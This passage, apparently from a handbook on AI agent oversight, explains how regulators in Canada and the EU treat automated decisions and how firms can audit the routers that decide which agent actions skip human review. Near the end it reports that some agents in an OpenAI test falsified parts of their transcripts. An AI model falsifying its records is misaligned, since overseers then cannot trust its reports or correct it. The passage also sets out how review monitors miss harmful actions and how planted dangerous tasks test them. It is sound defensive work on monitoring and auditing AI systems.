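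The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a set of draft amendments, kept the requirement that a human make the final decision at levels III and IV. For levels I and II, it proposed that people take part in quality checks and be able to override the system, and that a senior official approve the system.

A router can fall under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making even if an official decides every case. Under the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers a system that sorts applications by complexity using criteria a machine has defined. It doesn't cover sorting by a fixed legal criterion such as age, because that takes no judgment.

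The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat publishes its scoring method in the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The tool has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points in total, and 41 about safeguards. If the safeguards earn at least 80% of the points available for them, the risk score drops by 15%. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level, and level III begins at 51%.

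Suppose a system scores 90 points for risk, or 53%. This puts it at level III, so a person must make the final decision. With enough safeguards, the score falls to 76.5, or 45%. The system is then at level II and may decide alone, although a wrong decision would harm the person affected just as much.

The questionnaire also scores things other than the stakes. Questions about the system's impact and the type of decision carry at most 60 of the 169 points. No real system would score the maximum on both and nothing elsewhere, but one that did would score 36% and land in level II, so severe consequences alone can't trigger the requirement for a human decision. The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so ignorance about a risk can lower the level, whereas a cautious router would raise it.

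### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act lists sensitive uses of AI, including hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. An AI system intended for a listed use normally counts as high-risk and must meet extra requirements. Under Article 6(3), however, it doesn't count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. A system for a listed use that profiles people is always high-risk.

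The provider, usually the company that built the system, makes that judgment itself. Article 6(4) requires it to document its reasoning before putting the system on the market and to show the document to national authorities on request. The 2024 text also requires the provider to register the system in an EU database. As at Meta, the party that wants to launch assesses its own product, but the provider has to leave a record that an outsider can later dispute.

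Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, resist the tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. The article doesn't require a person to approve every result, but when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Other high-risk systems could let some cases through without review and still comply, as long as the oversight suits the risk.

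These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since July 27, postponed them until December 2, 2027 for systems on the list and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already applies, and it regulates decisions rather than systems. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

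A lender's router might send out confident loan refusals automatically and pass doubtful ones to staff. Article 22 covers the automatic refusals, so the lender must still offer human review, however high the confidence score. But that review happens only after the refusal, and only if the applicant asks for it. Having an employee approve whatever the system recommends may not exempt the lender. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

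Both European laws and the Canadian directive mainly cover decisions about people. They usually give little guidance on who should approve a coding agent's actions, such as deleting a branch or restarting a server, so that is left to the vendor, the administrator and the user.

### The case for insiders and the case for outsiders

The people who build or use a system know most about it, including the limits that a permission checker can't infer. They can also keep up as it changes. Soldani checked the first edition of the handbook against Claude Code 2.1.241 in late August 2026 and the next edition against 2.1.322 on November 12, 81 version numbers and 81 days later. By comparison, the Canadian directive is due for review every two years.

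But insiders gain when work skips review. Anthropic reports that users of auto mode on its business plans ship about 25% more pull requests, though this compares people who chose auto mode with people who didn't, so the mode may not be the cause. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Anthropic has an interest in both numbers because it sells the use of its models, and employers want the extra output. Anthropic also produced or commissioned the evidence behind the new default. None of this makes the decision wrong, and a serious accident would drive customers away, but it is a reason to want someone else to check the decision.

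The earlier rule for when review pays, q × p × c > r, shows how the conflict of interest works. If the person setting the rule bears only a share *s* of the cost of an error, that person will choose review only when

**q × p × s × c > r**

In the earlier example, a $5 review paid for itself when an error would cost more than $500. If nine-tenths of the loss falls on customers or colleagues, *s* is 0.1 and the threshold rises to $5,000. Even if everyone is careful and honest, tasks where an error would cost between $500 and $5,000 then go unreviewed, although reviewing them would save money overall.

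Outsiders have the opposite bias, toward too much review. A regulator takes the blame for an accident but doesn't pay for the reviewers' time. If it counts only a tenth of the $5 cost of a review, it will demand review wherever an error costs more than $50, which wastes money on tasks where an error costs between $50 and $500. It may also exhaust reviewers with harmless cases. Still, an outsider can count harm to people who have no say in the settings file. It can also hold competitors to the same rules, so that a careful vendor doesn't lose customers to one with looser defaults.

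Whether the developer or someone outside the project should set the rules seems to depend on who gets hurt. A developer who risks only their own project bears nearly all of the loss and knows the most about it, so there is little reason to overrule them. The case for an outside rule gets stronger as more of the loss falls on others.

Most compromises split the work. In Canada, central officials write the questions and set the consequences, while the department answers the questions and publishes its answers. Outside experts must also review any system at level II or above. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* lists academics, civil-society researchers and third-party vendors among those who qualify. A department may be paying the vendor that reviews its system, and that vendor could want another contract.

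Claude Code's permission rules divide authority differently: anyone can add a ban, but only the person who controls a ban can lift it. This suits the conflict of interest well because a developer in a hurry can make the router stricter than the employer wants, which adds some delay, but can't make it looser. The classifier's exceptions lack that protection but reduce false alarms.

Insiders' knowledge and interests are hardest to separate when they request exceptions, because the person asking usually understands the case best and also wants the request approved. A Canadian department that can't meet a requirement of the directive has to write down why, get approval from the official responsible for the project and the department's chief information officer, and then apply to a government-wide review board. A firm could use a lighter version for its agents, in which developers propose exceptions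 and someone who doesn't share their deadline approves them.

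## How to audit the router

An *audit* checks a sample of the tasks the router cleared, to estimate how often it misses harmful ones. Incident lists and human review records can't provide this miss rate. Reviewers look at the tasks the router sends them, so a firm soon learns when the router has stopped something harmless, but it learns that the router has cleared something harmful only if the damage shows. Most audit checks come after a task has taken effect, so they don't count as review and can protect only later tasks.

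### Outcomes that depend on the decision

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes the difficulty using the example of bail. If a judge releases a defendant, the court later sees whether that person returns for the hearing. If the judge refuses bail, nobody can know what the defendant would have done. The paper uses the term *selective labels* for outcomes that are visible after only one of the possible decisions. The released defendants are not a random sample, because judges picked them, sometimes for reasons that aren't in any record. A router also produces selective labels, but the stricter decision reveals the outcome, because sending a task to review is how people find out whether the AI did it correctly.

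Their method, contraction, uses differences between judges. If cases reach judges roughly at random, the most lenient judge will have released many people whom a stricter one would have jailed, and their outcomes are known. Researchers let an algorithm choose whom to jail from the people the lenient judge released until its release rate matches the stricter judge's. They then compare how often the remaining defendants fail to appear with how often those released by the stricter judge do. A firm could do something similar by assigning tasks at random to either a strict or a lax version of its router, then using reviews under the strict version to see what the lax one lets through.

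Contraction can't help with tasks that every version of the router exempts from review. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) address a related gap in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*. They fill in the missing outcomes where experts consistently make the same decision, which relies on consistency being a sign of correctness. Applying this method to a router would mean assuming that read-only actions are safe because every version exempts them, and an audit ought to test that assumption.

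Medical researchers call their version of the problem *verification bias*, where patients who test positive get the definitive examination but most who test negative don't. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example with 500 patients.

| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Biopsies that found cancer |
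|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Biopsies found 55 cancers, 50 of which the scan had flagged, but only a tenth of the patients with normal scans had a biopsy. Scaling up each group to account for the patients without biopsies gives about 67 cancers among the abnormal scans and 50 among the normal ones. The scan therefore catches about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%, compared with 91% among biopsied patients alone. In a router's terms, the miss rate is 43% instead of 9%.

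The correction assumes that patients who had a biopsy resemble those with the same scan result who did not. It is also sensitive to small changes in the number of cancers found. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected figure would be 77%. With one it would be 87%, and with none 100%. If a firm has checked only 40 cleared tasks, finding a few more or fewer errors would likewise change its estimate substantially.

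Researchers often overlook this bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals that found it in 54% of them. A subtler form occurs when the two groups are examined differently. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans in which 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal results had the definitive test for a blood clot. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of later signs of a clot. A firm does much the same if its staff inspect every stopped task closely but count a cleared task as correct when nobody complains.

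Ignoring the cleared tasks can make an estimate look more precise. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) tests a method for estimating dollar totals from administrative texts, in which a machine labels some texts and people read a sample of the rest. If the confidence interval accounts only for the texts that people sample from, it leaves out the machine's errors. In three of 30 trials at one setting, the machine accepted every text and the interval shrank to zero width.

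### Checking tasks at random

The most direct remedy is to have someone check a random sample of cleared tasks. If one cleared task in 2,000 is harmful and a firm checks 200 a day, it will find one harmful task every ten days on average, but in more than a third of ten-day periods it will find none.

What can a firm conclude from finding nothing? Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, answered this for surgeons who reported operations without complications. If *n* cases contain no bad event, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3 ÷ *n*, known as the *rule of three*. It follows from asking how high the true rate *p* could be while still leaving a 5% chance of *n* clean cases:

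(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

*Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* applies this kind of reasoning to what is effectively a router. A hospital short of heart monitors starts placing low-risk patients in ordinary beds, and the first 100 come to no harm. By the rule of three, the risk of harm could still be as high as 3%.

For 3,000 clean checks the limit is 0.1%, the same as for certifying a confidence threshold before release. If the router clears 10,000 tasks a day, those could include up to ten harmful ones at that limit. Lowering the limit to one a day would take 30,000 clean checks. At 200 checks a day, that would take 150 days, and the router and the agents would probably have changed by then.

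The rule also holds only if the people checking notice every harmful task. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection was before drawing conclusions from zero events. If auditors notice a share *q* of harmful tasks, the limit becomes 3 ÷ (*n* × *q*). After 3,000 clean checks, the limit is 0.2% if they notice half, and 0.7% if they do no better than the testers who stopped 13.6% of planted commands. Auditors should do better than those testers, since they have more time and can see what the action did, but a firm also needs to measure *q*.

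### Looking harder where trouble is likely

Random checks are a slow way to find rare events. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (2019) explains how YouTube estimates the share of videos that break its rules, and says that keeping the relative error to at most 20% takes roughly 100 violating examples. If one task in 2,000 is harmful, finding 100 harmful tasks would take about 200,000 random checks, or 1,000 days at 200 checks a day.

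The alternative is to check suspicious tasks more often and then correct for having done so. Each harmful task that the auditors find counts as 1 ÷ (its chance of selection). Suppose a router clears 10,000 tasks a day, and 500 of them have some warning sign, such as a score close to the threshold or a failed attempt just before. The firm checks 100 tasks from each group every day. Over ten days, the figures might be:

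| | Suspicious tasks | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| Harmful (unknown to the firm) | 40 | 10 |
| Checked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tasks that each check stands for | 5 | 95 |
| Harmful tasks found, on average | 8 | 0.1 |

The same 2,000 checks spread evenly would find one harmful task on average. If the auditors find eight in the suspicious group and none in the other, the estimate is 8 × 5 = 40 harmful tasks in 100,000, or 0.04%. Someone who forgot the weights would divide eight by 2,000 and report 0.4%, which is ten times too high.

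Weighted sampling has two drawbacks. In about one audit in ten, the auditors will also find a harmful ordinary task, which counts for 95 and raises the estimate from 40 to 135. The upper limit for ordinary tasks is also higher. With 1,000 clean checks, the rule of three allows up to 285 harmful tasks among the 95,000. Even sampling would have put about 1,900 checks there and, if they were also clean, lowered the limit to 150. Weighted sampling is better for finding misses to fix, but even sampling can be better for showing that the ordinary tasks are safe.

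Dividing tasks into groups also gives some protection against a poor warning sign. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) splits cases into groups and, within each group, favours the cases that seem most likely to be wrong. On a set of handwritten digits with a 1% error rate, 100 checks chosen this way were about as precise as 900 random ones. On a small breast-cancer dataset, favouring suspicious cases without the groups was slightly worse than choosing at random, because the warning sign was a poor guide to errors. Adding the groups made it better than random. On another set of digits, the simpler method did better than the combination.

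Pinterest has run a system like this daily for more than a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give each post a weight of

views × (risk score + a small constant)

The constant gives every post some chance of selection, including posts the risk model rates as harmless. A firm auditing an agent could use reach instead of views, but it would still need the constant, because reweighting the sample cannot account for a kind of task that had no chance of being selected.

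### Planting dangerous tasks

A sample of the router's tasks will contain few harmful ones because harmful tasks are rare. A firm can instead plant dangerous tasks and count how many the router clears without review. Because the firm knows how many it planted, it can calculate a miss rate, which it can't do from a list of incidents alone. If the router clears 30 of 300 planted tasks, its miss rate on tasks like those is 10%.

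OpenAI tested Auto-review on synthetic cases because, as Trębacz and colleagues explain, its internal traffic contains too few dangerous situations. In production, the company monitors how often Codex asks to leave the sandbox, how often the reviewer approves, how much delay it adds and how often users override it. Those figures help measure friction, but none counts harmful actions that the reviewer approved. The company also has people and AI systems try to break the reviewer.

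A planted task should enter where real tasks enter, so that the test covers any exemptions applied before a task reaches the router's model. The test must also include a way to intercept the action if the router clears the task. The main weakness of this method is that testers plant only the dangers they have thought of. Before the false tip in Philadelphia, few testers would have planted a task involving a police form.

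Random audits can check the miss rate measured with planted tasks. If that rate is 10% and the router stops 900 truly harmful tasks in a month, it should let through about 100 others (900 × 0.1 ÷ 0.9). If the estimate from random audits is closer to 300, the planted tasks are probably too easy to catch.

The audit queue also needs planted tasks with known answers, some harmful and some safe, to measure how many problems the auditors miss and how often they object to good work. The auditors shouldn't be able to tell which tasks are planted.

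### Comparing routers on the same tasks

Before replacing a router, a firm can run the new one alongside it and record what the new one would have done, while the old one still decides which tasks skip review. To compare the two, people only need to check the tasks on which they disagree. A harmful task that both would clear counts against both, so it doesn't affect the difference between them.

Suppose the firm checks the 300 tasks on which the old and new routers disagree. The old router clears 120 of them, including six harmful ones, and the new router clears the other 180, including two harmful ones. The new router would therefore let through four fewer harmful tasks and stop 64 fewer safe ones. The firm still doesn't know either router's miss rate, because both may clear many of the same harmful tasks, which these checks don't cover.

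An auditor can replay old decisions to find out why a router made a mistake. The auditor resubmits a recorded action without running it and changes one thing, such as the model, the rules or the information about the target. Yang and colleagues used this method for their experiment on stated limits, and wrote those limits before looking at the results. They also repeated the original condition each time, because verdicts vary from run to run and an auditor who compared a new replay with the old log could mistake random variation for an improvement.

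Neither method shows how the agent would have reacted to a different decision, because the agent never receives one. A firm should therefore follow a successful trial with a limited release, and keep sampling during the release.

### What the sample can leave out

A sample drawn from the router's own log may omit most of the agent's work. In OpenAI's illustration of 10,000 actions, an audit of Auto-review's approvals would cover only 7% of the actions that ran without a person's approval. To cover them all, the auditor has to sample from a record of everything the agent did, including actions that a fixed rule exempted from review.

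A router with a low average error rate can also have a high one for a particular group of tasks. Pinterest stores enough about each sampled post to split one sample by country, age of content or part of the site. This avoids drawing a separate sample for each group, but each group gets few checks. If 3,000 checks find no errors but include only 60 payroll changes, the upper limit on the error rate for payroll changes is 5%. When the tasks are decisions about people, the groups should include those that discrimination law protects. Leitão and colleagues warn that a deferral system that ignores fairness can make existing disparities worse.

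Drift is harder to see in cleared tasks than in reviewed ones. A router that learns from its reviews can even keep repeating a mistake. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* explains that if a system overestimates how good one kind of answer is, it stops sending those answers to experts and loses the feedback that would correct it. The paper's router starts from a pessimistic estimate and sends more cases to experts until it has evidence. Always reviewing a small random sample of cleared tasks would serve the same purpose.

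Thresholds can change without anyone deciding to accept more risk. In that paper's model, the router can't defer questions once the experts' queue is full, so every new question gets the AI's answer, however doubtful. A manager who loosens a threshold to clear a backlog also lets more doubtful answers through. An auditor should compare the threshold in force at each decision with the approved one, and examine misses from the busiest days separately.

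Finally, the audit should check whether someone defined "needed review" before seeing the results. Suppose 3,000 checks turn up six questionable tasks, and the team then decides that none of them really needed review. The upper limit on the miss count falls from about 0.4% of cleared tasks to 0.1%, even though the router hasn't changed. Some cases will be hard to classify under any definition. The audit should report those separately and calculate the limit twice, once counting them as misses and once not.

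### Models as auditors

Human checks are expensive, so it's tempting to let a language model grade every cleared task. Dobi and colleagues report that model labelling at Pinterest costs less than a tenth as much as human labelling, with decisions of similar quality. They also show why it can give a badly wrong count of rare events. If θ is the true share of harmful tasks, *r* the share of those that the grader catches and *f* the share of safe tasks that it wrongly flags, then

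measured share = *r* × θ + *f* × (1 − θ)

Suppose an audit covers 10,000 cleared tasks, five of them harmful, and uses a grader that catches 90% of harmful tasks and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. The grader will flag about 104 tasks, of which only four or five are harmful. The measured rate of harmful tasks will be 1.04%, about 20 times the true rate of 0.05%.

A firm can solve the equation for θ and correct the count, but it has to know *f* very accurately. If it knows only that *f* is between 0.8% and 1.2%, the corrected rate could be anything from zero to 0.27%. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which uses a model to search police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy, warns that when about one case in 1,000 is positive, the corrected count is meaningless unless specificity is nearly perfect.

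The same grader is much more useful as a filter. The 104 tasks it flags include four or five harmful ones, though reviewers may not notice them. A random sample of 104 tasks a day would include a harmful one on only about one day in 20. The firm can treat the flagged tasks as a suspicious group and check all of them, but it still needs a random sample of the tasks the grader passed.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of agents doing business tasks, model graders judged whether each of an agent's turns was grounded in the evidence. Two people then checked a sample of 60 turns that the graders had passed and 60 that they had flagged. Both agreed with all 60 passes, but one agreed with only 32 of the flags and the other with only 30. The graders had passed 18,106 turns in total. With no errors found in a sample of 60, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 5% on the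 error rate, so up to about 900 of those passes could be wrong.

An audit is much less reassuring if the grader makes the same mistakes as the router. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) found an extreme case in a collection of 400,000 labelled documents. Tools that look for wrong labels often train a model on the existing labels and flag those it disagrees with. The errors in this collection were frequent and consistent because nobody had specified the boundaries between categories. The model learned the errors and predicted them with high confidence, so people had to measure the error rate themselves.

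A grader built on the router's own model, with a similar prompt, may approve the same tasks the router approved. It could catch 90% of planted tasks but only 20% of the router's real misses, so it would flag only one of the five harmful tasks above. The fairest test of the grader uses misses that people found in a random sample. A model from another company may make different mistakes, but it can't supply a fact missing from the log, such as a limit the user never stated.

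### Auditors and their logs

The person who chose the threshold shouldn't choose the sample or decide what counts as a miss, and neither should a team whose deadline depends on coverage. An independent auditor can do both, but may not know, for example, whether a deletion was wanted. The owner of the affected system can supply those facts, while the auditor makes the final decision.

Outsiders can check the method, but what they can learn depends on their access. Analysis Group's *YouTube's VVR Methodology* assesses statistically how YouTube measures the share of views that go to videos breaking its rules. The assessment was based on detailed descriptions of the sampling, not on the code. Those descriptions are enough to judge whether the design is sound, but they wouldn't reveal whether the code drew the sample differently.

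An auditor of a router needs records that many products don't keep by default:

| Record | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Every action, including exempt ones | To sample from everything that ran |
| The router's exact input, model version and rules | To replay the decision |
| The score, and the threshold at that moment | To see whether someone moved the threshold |
| The router's full stated reason | To sort misses by cause |
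| Each task's chance of selection for audit | To weight the results |
| The state before and after the action | To judge what harm it did |

In one run of Codex's checker with the limits stated, 17 misses remained, and Yang and colleagues couldn't explain ten of them because the complete reasons hadn't been saved. The agent must not be able to edit the records, since some agents in OpenAI's July test falsified parts of their transcripts.

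The auditors' work should be recorded too. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes a minimum set of figures for human reviewers, including how long they take, how often they accept a machine's error, how often they change something that was right, how much they agree with one another and how many cases they leave unresolved. If review time and the number of errors found both fall, reviewers may just be reading less.

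### When a finding should lower coverage

A firm should decide in advance which audit findings will send more tasks to human review, because people will find reasons afterwards to treat each miss as a special case. If the harm is severe and irreversible, a single miss should be enough for the firm to start sending that kind of task to review the same day, and to continue until it understands what happened.

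Smaller harms have to be counted over time, so a rise in their rate takes longer to detect. Suppose a firm tolerates one harmful task in 2,000 and makes 200 random checks a day. At that rate, it should expect three misses in 30 days. If it lowers coverage after seven misses in that period, it will do so by chance in about 3% of months. But if the true rate doubles, the firm has only a 39% chance of noticing in the first month. A lower threshold would catch the increase sooner but cause more false alarms.

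*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that adjusts its confidence threshold automatically. The router sends every answer below the threshold to an expert and spot-checks the rest with a fixed probability. Each error that an expert finds moves the threshold. Suppose the firm wants at most 10% of errors to escape and spot-checks 2% of confident answers. An error below the threshold lowers it by 0.1 steps. An error found in a spot check raises it by 44 steps, because it represents about 50 unchecked errors. Over time, the increases and decreases balance when 10% of all errors go unchecked. This long-run limit holds even if the confidence scores are poor or the tasks change, though poor scores mean more checking.

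The guarantee is weak when errors are rare. The gap between the target and the actual share is at most

(1 ÷ step size + 1 ÷ spot-check probability) ÷ expected number of errors

With a step size of 0.01, this is 150 divided by the number of errors, so staying within ten percentage points takes 1,500 errors, or 3 million tasks at one error per 2,000. The threshold would also swing sharply, since a single error in a spot check could raise it from 0.5 to 0.94. Gibbs and colleagues tested the method on data where errors were far more common, including two sets of chatbot responses with error rates of 21% and 30%. For rare errors, they offer a version that limits unchecked errors as a share of all tasks. Both versions assume an expert who is always right, and neither gives extra weight to serious errors.

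### A plan for 10,000 cleared tasks a day

Suppose a firm's router clears 10,000 tasks a day, including those that a fixed rule exempts. The firm will tolerate one harmful task in 2,000 and can afford 200 human checks a day at $5 each. It has a written definition of harm, and it treats 500 of each day's tasks as suspicious because of a model grader's flags, a recent failure or a score near the threshold.

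| Daily work | Number | What 30 days of it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Random checks of the 9,500 ordinary tasks | 100 | Misses that nobody anticipated |
| Random checks of the 500 suspicious tasks | 60 | Misses where the firm expects them |
| Tasks with known answers in the audit queue | 20 | How much the auditors catch |
| Second checks by another auditor | 20 | Whether auditors agree |
| Dangerous tasks planted in front of the router | 10 | The miss rate on known dangers |

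The first four rows use up the 200 checks. The planted tasks need no human check because the firm already knows the answers.

After 30 days, the auditors have found 12 harmful tasks among the 1,800 suspicious ones they checked and one among the 3,000 ordinary ones. Each suspicious task checked represents 8.3 tasks and each ordinary one represents 95, so the estimate is 100 + 95 = 195 harmful tasks. The auditors also caught only 80% of the harmful tasks with known answers. Dividing by 0.8 gives about 244 harmful tasks among the 300,000 cleared, or one in 1,230, which is worse than the firm's limit. Because the auditors found only one harmful ordinary task, the estimate of 95 is very uncertain. Before correcting for what auditors miss, the number could plausibly be anywhere from two to 530.

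The router cleared 30 of the 300 planted tasks, a miss rate of 10%, but its miss rate on real harmful tasks is higher. Reviewers confirmed 800 harmful tasks among those it stopped. If these reviewers also catch 80% of harmful tasks, the router stopped about 1,000. It let through 244, so its miss rate on real tasks is roughly 244 ÷ 1,244, or 20%. The firm should therefore use the 13 misses it found to write harder planted tasks.

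The audit also shows which tasks are worth reviewing. Auditors found harm in 12 of the 1,800 suspicious tasks they checked, or 0.67%. That figure is already *q* × *p*, the chance that a check finds something, so a $5 review is worthwhile if a harmful task costs more than $750. For ordinary tasks, the break-even cost is $15,000. If harm costs $2,000 on average, the firm should review all 500 suspicious tasks each day. This costs $2,500 a day and prevents about $6,700 in losses, provided the reviewers are as careful with 500 tasks a day as the auditors were with 60.

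The number of harmful tasks that get through would then fall to about 144 a month, just under the limit of 150. That margin is too small to rely on, because most of the estimate comes from one harmful task found among the ordinary ones. The firm can move the 60 daily checks it used for suspicious tasks to ordinary ones, and it should keep the threshold unchanged until it has several more months of results.
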